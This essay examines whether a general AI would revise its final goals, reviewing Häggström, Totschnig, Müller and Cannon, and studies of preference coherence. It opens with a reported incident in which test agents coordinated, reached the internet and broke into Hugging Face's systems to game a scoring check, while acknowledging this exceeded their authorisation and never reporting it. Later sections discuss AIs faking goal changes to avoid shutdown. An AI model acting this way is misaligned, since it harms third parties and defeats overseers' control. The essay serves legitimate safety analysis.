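The superhuman systems that Müller and Cannon could name in 2021 played board games. Leading models now do much more varied work. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records of what AI agents had done and thought, most of them extremely long. Copies of the model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they were often unreliable, and one invented differences between two datasets. Still, no chess program could have attempted the job. Other copies of the model had also taken part in the events it was analysing.

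Those events took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The models worked as agents, which could take long series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

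OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

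#### What the agents were after

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, which nobody intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right data for any task without breaking into anything.

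According to METR, the agents could then have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got the data. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this imaginary check. They attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, hoping to find information there about how the scoring system worked.

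METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main reason for around 60% was to understand or get hold of the scoring system, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

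This is quite close to Omohundro's story about the chess computer. The agents began with one piece of software, then turned to the system that would score them, the records of their own actions and finally another company's computers. Each became relevant because it might help them or other agents pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This fits METR's evidence, since many of the agents began pursuing a passing score regardless of how they got it.

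Agents had also looked beyond their tasks in work other than hacking tests. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to get around its internet restrictions. Four days later another agent needed a missing file about proteins, so it left a note asking any other agent with the file to upload it.

#### What they wrote about permission

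Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents may not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings a month later make it hard to believe that the agents didn't consider their behaviour cheating.

In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but it checked only 10 to 30 of the records for this.

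Ethical concerns sometimes changed what an agent did. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents for their consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

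METR found that such concerns only rarely limited the agents' actions. Its search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group, but none of them did either. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report but didn't look for one.

#### What this means for the narrow horn

These records may partly support Müller and Cannon, who predicted that an AI able to widen its frame so far would also think about right and wrong, as these agents did. A model that can ask whether an action is ethical is not a clear example of an AI that can't question its goals, so the incident can't show directly what such an AI would do.

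However, thinking about ethics did not help the agents widen their frames. Where it had any effect, it made an agent do less. The agents got as far as they did by learning about their surroundings, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, all of which could serve a fixed goal. An agent that never asked whether the attack was ethical would probably have been no worse at it. Even the agents that did ask mostly questioned whether it was acceptable to break into a company to pass a test, rather than whether passing the test mattered.

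The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is a harder case because it doesn't fit the picture of an AI with a single goal of its own. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn how the scoring system worked. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then gave in when others urged it on. Perhaps these agents had a broader goal than passing their own tests. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the sacrifices, but METR did not investigate this. The agents made the sacrifices to help other agents cheat, so their behavior is not evidence that they had judged their final goals by an independent standard.

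Written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused an action. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the important passages, and warned that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately presented a misleading picture.

None of this came close to threatening humanity's existence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not find that they had developed a general way to fool the scoring system by 13 July. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. METR's investigation did not cover whether agents would have been willing to do more serious harm in other circumstances. The delay in detection is less comforting, since OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity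 until 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The agents were also much better at widening their frames than at judging what belonged in them. One of the main organisers thought that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs that the agents had to break into. METR couldn't find out why some agents believed this, and the agents that looked for a connection found none. An AI trying to overpower humanity could not succeed if it made many mistakes like this, but it would avoid them by understanding the world better, which it could do without asking whether its final goal was good.

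## Whether a general intelligence would question its final goals

Even if an AI could threaten humanity without questioning its final goals, it might still question them, and according to premise 3 of the dilemma, it would then revise bad ones. Müller and Cannon think human experience gives us reason to expect something like this. Even someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up.

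### What AlphaGo+++ could think

Müller and Cannon call their vastly improved version of AlphaGo "AlphaGo+++", and list 14 thoughts it might have. They believe that the standard argument for existential risk makes four of these accessible to the program:

- It can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would help it to achieve its goals.
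- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

The other ten are supposedly inaccessible:

- Superior play is a more honourable way to win than bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- World domination would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
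- Stabbing a human hurts them, so it should avoid doing so, other things being equal.
- Some things matter more than its winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- It is better for overall utility to be as high as possible than as low as possible.

Müller and Cannon complain that the line between the two lists is arbitrary. In reply, Häggström calls a thought weakly accessible if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. All 14 thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence.

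Strong accessibility depends on whether the thought is true. Häggström's example is that a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon consists of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. AlphaGo+++ might likewise be too intelligent to conclude that killing all humans has negative utility.

Häggström argues that to an agent like AlphaGo+++, whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means "fewer wins". The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is then false as AlphaGo+++ understands it. "Other things being equal" holds the number of wins fixed, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero. Similarly, "better" means "wins more games", so keeping a promise that affects no game is no better than breaking it.

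The second list is more mixed than it appears in this exchange. The thought about world domination is largely a prediction about what would happen to people, and an AI would probably need to make that prediction to plan its takeover. An AI could also prefer consistent goals just because conflicting goals waste effort that it could spend on Go. It could agree that some goals are better than others, since a program with the goal of winning at Go will win more often than one with the goal of losing.

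The word "should" has different meanings in the two lists. AlphaGo+++ "should" kill all humans in the sense that this would serve its goal, but it "should" avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. It can reach the first conclusion from facts about the world and its goal of winning, but the second requires a standard that doesn't come from Go.

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, can object that "better" has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Häggström is sceptical but accepts that his reply would fail if such truths existed, a superintelligence could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them.

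Häggström also thinks humans change their goals more readily than his imagined AIs because we lack clear insight into what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones and are easily influenced. He thinks the closest human equivalent of a paperclip maximiser's dedication may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and few people would say they have clear insight into what matters to them. The example makes single-mindedness look more like a defect than Häggström intends.

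### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways an intelligent agent might keep acting on a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They answer all four by pointing to human experience.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because an AI that couldn't would not fit the definition of superintelligence. This argument applies only to superintelligence, and a less capable AI that was still dangerous might be unable to reflect on its goals.

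Häggström considers it an open question whether an AI that could reflect on its final goals would do so. Humans seem to find it useful to look at their lives from outside, and we do this more than other animals. If we extrapolate "wildly", as he puts it, a superintelligence might do it more than we do. But he thinks the answer may depend on how people design the AI, in which case an AI that can reflect on its goals won't necessarily do so.

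Häggström also rules out an AI that revises its goals without acting on the revision, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. An AI that announced a new goal but kept pursuing the old one would not have changed its goal under this definition. People could still face such an AI and be misled by its announcement.

That leaves an AI that reflects on its final goal and keeps it. Häggström thinks this is what would usually happen.

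Müller and Cannon's appeal to human experience shows that a general intelligence *can* revise its goals, but not that every one will. It is also hard to tell when a person has changed a final goal. Someone who leaves law for medicine may have wanted to be useful all along and found a better way to do it.

### The goal-preservation argument

Suppose that an AI's final goal is to maximise U, and that it is considering whether to maximise V instead. It still has U when it makes this choice, so it uses U to compare the two options. It will adopt V only if:

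expected U if it adopts V > expected U if it keeps U

V affects this calculation only by changing what the AI will do later. The AI doesn't compare the options by how much V each would produce. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) likewise states that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to better results as judged by its current one.

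Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI that maximises paperclips is considering whether to protect forests instead, and predicts these results:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Adopt the forest goal | 2,000 | 50,000 |

Adopting the forest goal would save 49,990 more hectares of forest but produce 998,000 fewer paperclips. The AI judges the options only by the paperclip column, so it keeps its current goal. It may fully understand that a forest-protecting AI would make the opposite choice.

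The argument also applies to good goals. If engineers managed to give an AI a goal that was good for humanity, the AI would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to replace that goal with a worse one.

#### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues against the view that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals for the sake of achieving them. Their objection, which they call the timing problem, is that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. It therefore isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals.

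Even if dropping a goal is not irrational, we may still be able to predict that an AI won't do it. An AI that still has the goal of making paperclips has the option of changing that goal. If it ranks its options by how many paperclips will ever exist, it will rank this one low.

The prediction depends on the AI caring about the future. An AI that cared only about making paperclips today would lose nothing by changing its goal at midnight.

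#### The circularity Häggström admits

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

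Häggström later concedes that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. If moral truths could compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to follow them, such stable goals might be impossible.

Miller and colleagues reason similarly about wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success. If an AI discovers that it can directly raise the internal counter that records its progress, they prefer to say that we were mistaken about its final goal, which was to maximise that number all along.

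This way of describing a change of goal is harmless in a thought experiment, where the author can stipulate the final goal, but it is less useful for predicting what a real AI will do. "Make paperclips" and "make paperclips until you find something worthier" could produce identical behaviour for years. We might learn which goal the AI had only when it came across something worthier and either switched or kept making paperclips. So we can use the goal-preservation argument to predict what an AI with a particular final goal would do, but not whether an AI that people build would have that kind of goal.

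### When an AI gains by changing its goal

An AI may sometimes get more of what it wants now by wanting something else later. The kidnapped paperclip maximiser changed its goal in return for 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, following the same rule that normally leads an AI to keep its goal.

Häggström points out that the result depends on which decision theory a rational agent should follow. The maximiser gives in under the two classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems to refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory its proponents developed partly with such blackmail in mind. The captor can read the maximiser's code, so if the code shows that threats won't work, the captor has less reason to make them.

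Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to account for most changes of this kind. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. In their main story, an AI that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could not credibly promise to look after them, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it alters itself to care equally about paperclips and what its programmers want.

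The bargain is easy to work out with more invented numbers. Suppose that the AI would make 1,000,000 paperclips with its old goal and 600,000 with the mixed one. The programmers can inspect its goals. There is a 40% chance that they will leave it running if it keeps the old goal, and a 95% chance if it adopts the mixed one:

- Keep the old goal: 0.40 × 1,000,000 = 400,000 expected paperclips
- Adopt the mixed goal: 0.95 × 600,000 = 570,000 expected paperclips

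The AI adopts the mixed goal. If nobody could switch it off, it would keep its old goal, because that would yield 1,000,000 paperclips and the mixed goal 600,000.

Miller and colleagues say that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because such an AI needn't worry about how others treat it. An AI has the most reason to adopt goals that people like while people can still stop it, which makes this exception to the thesis much less reassuring.

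The order of events in the story could help us, though, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has changed its goal and no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. But it would have served its old goal even better by only pretending to change. The AI suspects that its earlier self might have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal, and it spends considerable computing power looking for one. Its programmers would have at least as much reason to worry about such a mechanism.

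Many of the paper's other examples have nothing to do with becoming kinder. In one, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An AI that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent is an AI using the same tactic. In another, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, in the hope that its enemies will make lots of them to hurt it. This would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

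Miller and colleagues use such cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment. The weak version holds only that they are compatible in *some* environment. Because an AI under pressure from others may not keep its original goal, these examples count against the strong version but not the weak one.

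As in the kidnapping story, the AIs in these examples never judge their final goals by an independent standard, so the examples don't show that reflection leads an AI to better goals.

### Goals as paths

A series of changes can also leave an AI with a goal it would originally have hated. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, each changes its goal to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because they expect peace to produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for a universe without paperclips.

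Each change served the goal the AI had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants paperclips gone. When it first changed its goal, it could have prevented this by also making itself unwilling to change again unless the new goal served its original one, though its allies might then have trusted it less.

Häggström, who credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea, suggests picturing an AI's final goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals. The point may eventually stop at a goal that the AI has no reason to leave.

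According to Häggström, the orthogonality thesis suggests that most goals are possible end points for an AI's goals as they change. If any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and follow an objective morality, there would be only one end point. There might also be a moderate number, or none if an AI's goals never stopped changing.

If there were a moderate number of end points, an AI's first goal would still matter, because different starting goals could lead to different end points. In mathematics, the set of starting points that lead to a given end point is called its basin of attraction. Alignment researchers would have to work out which end points were good for humanity and make sure that an AI started in the basin of one of them. They couldn't give a superintelligence any lasting goal they liked, but they also wouldn't have to specify its final goal perfectly.

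Even if AIs with different goals all converged on the same one, it might have nothing to do with morality. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with equal technology competing for scarce resources. The AIs don't coordinate to limit the competition, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes other AIs treat it well. The survivors might end up with almost the same goal, one with no obvious place for humans, because AIs that kept pursuing paperclips or anything else would have died out.

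Premise 3 therefore requires more than a change in goals. An AI that starts with bad goals would have to move away from bad goals in general, and it would have to do so because it had evaluated its goals.

### Whether current models have stable goals

The goal-preservation argument assumes an agent with a goal by which it can score every option. It isn't obvious that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, have anything like such a goal.

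Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for it by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders. They then tried to fit a utility function to the answers. It gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>, which allows for some inconsistency:

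probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the formula fits the answers well, the model's choices are close to those expected from an agent with a single ranking of outcomes.

The researchers found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

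#### Making the options better and worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, doubt that this is enough, because it can be easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Someone who prefers a new clinic to a new bridge should normally still prefer the clinic when it has better doctors. The paper tests whether models' preferences carry over to new cases in this way.

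They started with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had another AI model write three progressively worse and three progressively better versions of each. After checks by people and a further AI model, they kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders". They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 models passed this often:

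| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. Letting a model reason before it answered made more difference than size did, and even the smallest model with reasoning did better than the two larger ones without it.

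This test is hard because a model failed the whole comparison if it chose a statement 50% of the time and a slightly better version 48% of the time. But a model that always chose the ladder's statement would pass without distinguishing better versions from worse ones. AI models wrote the ladders and did much of the checking, so a low score could partly reflect differences in what models rate as better.

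The effect of reasoning suggests that thinking for longer can make a model's preferences more orderly, which isn't the same as making them more moral. For example, a perfectly consistent paperclip maximiser would score 100% if every ladder were about paperclips.

#### Consistent and inconsistent failures

In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, and concluded that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal was unlikely. He later helped to test the idea in current models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

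error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, since all of its error is then bias, and 1 when all of the error comes from inconsistency among its answers.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. A model with a firm goal to protect might be expected to respond more consistently, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what a model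 would do.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, but the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

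Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In an invented example, a weak model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a strong model has 0.01 and 0.03. Variance makes up 75% of the strong model's error, against 25% of the weak model's, so the strong model is more incoherent by this measure, yet its total error is only a tenth as large. If the task were to overpower humanity, the strong model could therefore be more dangerous despite its higher incoherence.

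In the discussion below the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The critique also argues that small models in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards a different goal. That seems right, so the experiment is a poor guide to which goals a capable AI would pursue.

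Hägele and colleagues chose tasks for which they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They make an exception for cases where it doesn't match, and worry that consistent pursuit of the wrong objective will come to dominate there as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face look more like these cases, since they kept trying to fool the scoring system for days.

If a model's preferences change from one attempt to the next, it may have no settled goal by which to reject a new one. The goal-preservation argument then gives little reason to expect its goals to stay the same. But they could change without the model judging the new ones better, and it could lose good goals as easily as bad ones.

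## Totschnig's argument that a general AI would revise its goals

Totschnig rejects the goal-preservation argument, according to which an AI could learn any amount about the world and still have its original final goal. He thinks an agent understands its goals through its beliefs about the world. If those beliefs change enough, the goal will change too, even if nobody has threatened the AI or offered it a bargain.

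### Full autonomy

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can decide by itself when to brake or change lanes, even though it can't give up the goal of driving people around. Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy", which Kant described as the capacity to "give oneself the law". Totschnig calls this stronger kind full autonomy, and his example is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to gaining knowledge or bringing about justice.

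Totschnig first argues only that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, without suggesting that anyone could build one today. He later makes a stronger claim, that "we can be sure" a general AI will not pursue just any goal we give it. The first claim is enough to refute the view that a rational agent would *never* change its final goal, which is how he states his opponents' position. But Bostrom already allows exceptions. Totschnig needs the stronger claim to dismiss the fear of a paperclip maximiser, because an AI that might change its goal might also keep it.

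### Two objections he does not rely on

People sometimes abandon a political cause after many years and devote themselves to their families, or the other way round. If humans can do this, perhaps machines can too. Totschnig reports the usual reply that evolution left humans with a jumble of instincts and social influences, so these people never had a truly final goal, whereas engineers could give a machine one. He grants that this probably explains some cases, but doesn't think it explains all of them.

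Being able to reconsider one's goals also looks like a mark of intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark suspects that the tendency to change goals grows with intelligence, and we would think someone mad if they wanted to turn everything in existence into office supplies. Bostrom replies that an AI may think very differently from us and might value what we call obstinacy as consistency.

Totschnig accepts the warning against imagining AI in our own image, but asks which features of human intelligence are peculiar to us and which any general intelligence would share. He notes that this is hard to answer because we know only one example of general intelligence. Someone who had only ever seen birds fly might think flight requires feathers, or dismiss wings as a quirk of birds.

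### What counts as a paperclip

Totschnig mainly objects to the idea that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. The two seem separate in today's machines, since the same self-driving car could be programmed to take people home, knock over stop signs or burn its fuel as fast as possible. But the car's model of the world covers only road traffic and stays fixed while it drives, whereas a general AI would keep learning about everything, including the things its goal refers to.

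Suppose a paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper and all the people in the world. Totschnig, borrowing a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether the objects it is making are still paperclips if nobody can ever use them as paperclips. If the AI decides they aren't, it will have no reason to turn the universe into them.

Petersen suggests that programmers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The metre, for instance, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so anyone who uses the definition relies on physicists' understanding of light, vacuums and time. If the theory behind a term turns out to be wrong, the agent may have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

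Some human terms have turned out to refer to nothing. Chemists, for example, once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. If they had built an AI to collect as much phlogiston as possible, it would eventually have learned that there is none. It could then have concluded that its goal was impossible, or tried to work out what the chemists would have wanted if they had known about oxygen. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

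Totschnig is right that a goal written in words can come to mean something its writers didn't expect. But an AI that reinterprets its goal need not treat people better. If it decides that paperclips must be usable, it has a reason to keep some paper and some people to clip it, but perhaps only as many as its definition requires, and it could keep those people in captivity.

It is also unclear whether an AI that reinterprets its goal has chosen that goal. Totschnig says we should count reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because nobody can predict the result. But suppose a will leaves everything to "my eldest child", and the executor discovers that the dead man had an older daughter nobody knew about. The executor will give the money to someone unexpected without having decided who *should* inherit it.

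This part of the argument weakens the case for thinking we can control AI more than it weakens the case for fearing it. The terms in a goal such as "serve humanity" are at least as open to interpretation as "paperclip", and an AI could reinterpret them in ways we would hate.

### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

Researchers have tried to work out how an AI could keep its goal when its picture of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may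 not contain atoms.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an AI usually care about what it does to the world, and an AI whose goal is defined by a signal may tamper with that signal.

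He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new ontology, the agent estimates how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one:

utility of a new state = the sum, over all old states, of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old state × utility of the old state)

A program finds these probabilities by looking for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. Each action should have matching effects in the two models and lead to matching observations for the agent.

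de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The program ran ten times from random starting points, and the best translation matched the old ends with the new ends. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

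His figures also make it possible to work out what would happen to a different goal. Suppose that the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, counting from the left:

| Original goal | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Location 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand at the third of four locations | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

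The agent would now go to the fourth location. That makes sense if what mattered was being one step from the right end, but not if it was being third from the left. The original goal didn't specify which, because in the old corridor they were the same place.

The corridor example supports Totschnig's point that a goal can change in meaning when an agent learns something new, but it also shows that a goal can stay almost the same after such a discovery. We can't infer much about a real AI from it, since de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The agent also doesn't question whether its goal is worth pursuing in either version of the example.

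### Whether a goal needs a value behind it

Totschnig concedes that his argument about meaning is speculative, and that defenders of goal preservation could say the goal nominally stays the same. He considers his next argument incontrovertible. A general AI would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only because of some value or principle it is meant to serve. A goal without such a basis would be "irrelevant and moot". The AI would therefore adopt only a goal that seemed valid to it in light of the values it recognised.

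Totschnig offers this as an answer to one version of the goal-preservation argument, which holds that only a higher goal could justify an agent in changing its final goal, and that by definition there is no higher goal. He replies that a value is higher than a final goal.

But if an AI makes paperclips to further some value, paperclips are not its final goal in Bostrom's sense. An office manager who buys paperclips to organize documents will stop when the office no longer uses paper, and Bostrom would expect an AI to drop an instrumental goal just as readily. The question is what would make an AI give up a goal it pursues for its own sake.

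Totschnig could answer that values are not just higher goals. Honesty, for example, may be something to respect rather than maximize. That is fair, but he would still have to explain why an AI built to pursue paperclips for their own sake would look for a value behind them.

An AI could understand that people expect goals to be justified without needing a justification for its own, just as an advertiser can understand people's guilt without sharing it.

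An AI that judged its own goal to be unjustified might still pursue it. People with a phobia of spiders often know that their fear is unreasonable, but they still leave the room. Someone who decides that her career serves nothing she cares about may well resign, but she has other concerns that her career was failing to serve, whereas an AI with a single final goal would have no other concerns.

Totschnig accuses his opponents of "maquinamorphizing" future AI, or imagining it as a machine of today that blindly carries out its task. Critics could make the opposite charge, that he imagines it as a self-critical human being. He may be right that any general intelligence would want reasons for its goals, but he says himself that this kind of question is hard to answer from a single example.

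### Four accounts of where values come from

Whether an AI would find new values may depend on where values come from. In his 2019 paper *The problem of superintelligence*, Totschnig considered the four main philosophical positions, and argued that a general AI should be expected to change its original goal on all of them:

- **Objectivist:** the AI finds values in the objective world.
- **Kantian:** it finds them through its own faculty of reason.
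- **Evolutionary:** it finds them in its own evolution.
- **Subjectivist:** it finds them in its own will.

The objectivist and Kantian accounts support Totschnig's argument most, because if they are right, an AI might discover values that its makers never gave it, though it would still have to care about them.

The evolutionary account is less promising. The closest thing an AI has to an evolutionary history is how its developers trained and selected it. If they selected it for making paperclips, an AI that looked to its origins for values might find that same goal. It might also find tendencies its developers never intended, as humans have found in themselves, but these would not necessarily be better.

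On the subjectivist account, the AI's values come from its own will. If it wants paperclips above all else, paperclips are valuable by the only standard it has. It might realise that it could want something else, but this gives it no reason to prefer the alternative, just as a person who learns that her favourite colour is a matter of taste doesn't usually change it.

So an AI could accept either the evolutionary or the subjectivist account and still keep its goal. Totschnig's claim that it would change its goal under all four accounts needs a further assumption, such as that the AI starts with no firm attachment to the goal it was given.

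### Changing a goal by mistake

The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that an AI may change its utility function, but for a more practical reason. The argument that it never would depends on the AI being a perfect reasoner, which is impossible because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. An AI might therefore change its utility function by mistake, even if it refused every action it believed would do so.

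An AI also will not necessarily choose the action with the highest expected utility. If time is short, it may do better to take the first action that is good enough, and it may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected payoff. Dennis also points out that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state to bring about rather than a quantity to maximise. Such an AI could aim for "enough paperclips" and stop once it had them.

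These points count against the claim that an AI could never change its goal, but they don't support the hope that it would choose a better one. An AI that altered its utility function by accident would not have reflected on its goal. If it knew that its model was unreliable, it would also have a reason to take precautions, perhaps by keeping a backup of its original goal.

Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about whether an AI must be able to change its utility function to be fully autonomous. She imagines an AI with the fixed aim of serving humanity, which makes paperclips while people need them and then moves on to something more useful. She expects Totschnig to say that this AI lacks full autonomy because its highest aim never changes. But many people would call it fully autonomous, and she doesn't think they would obviously be wrong.

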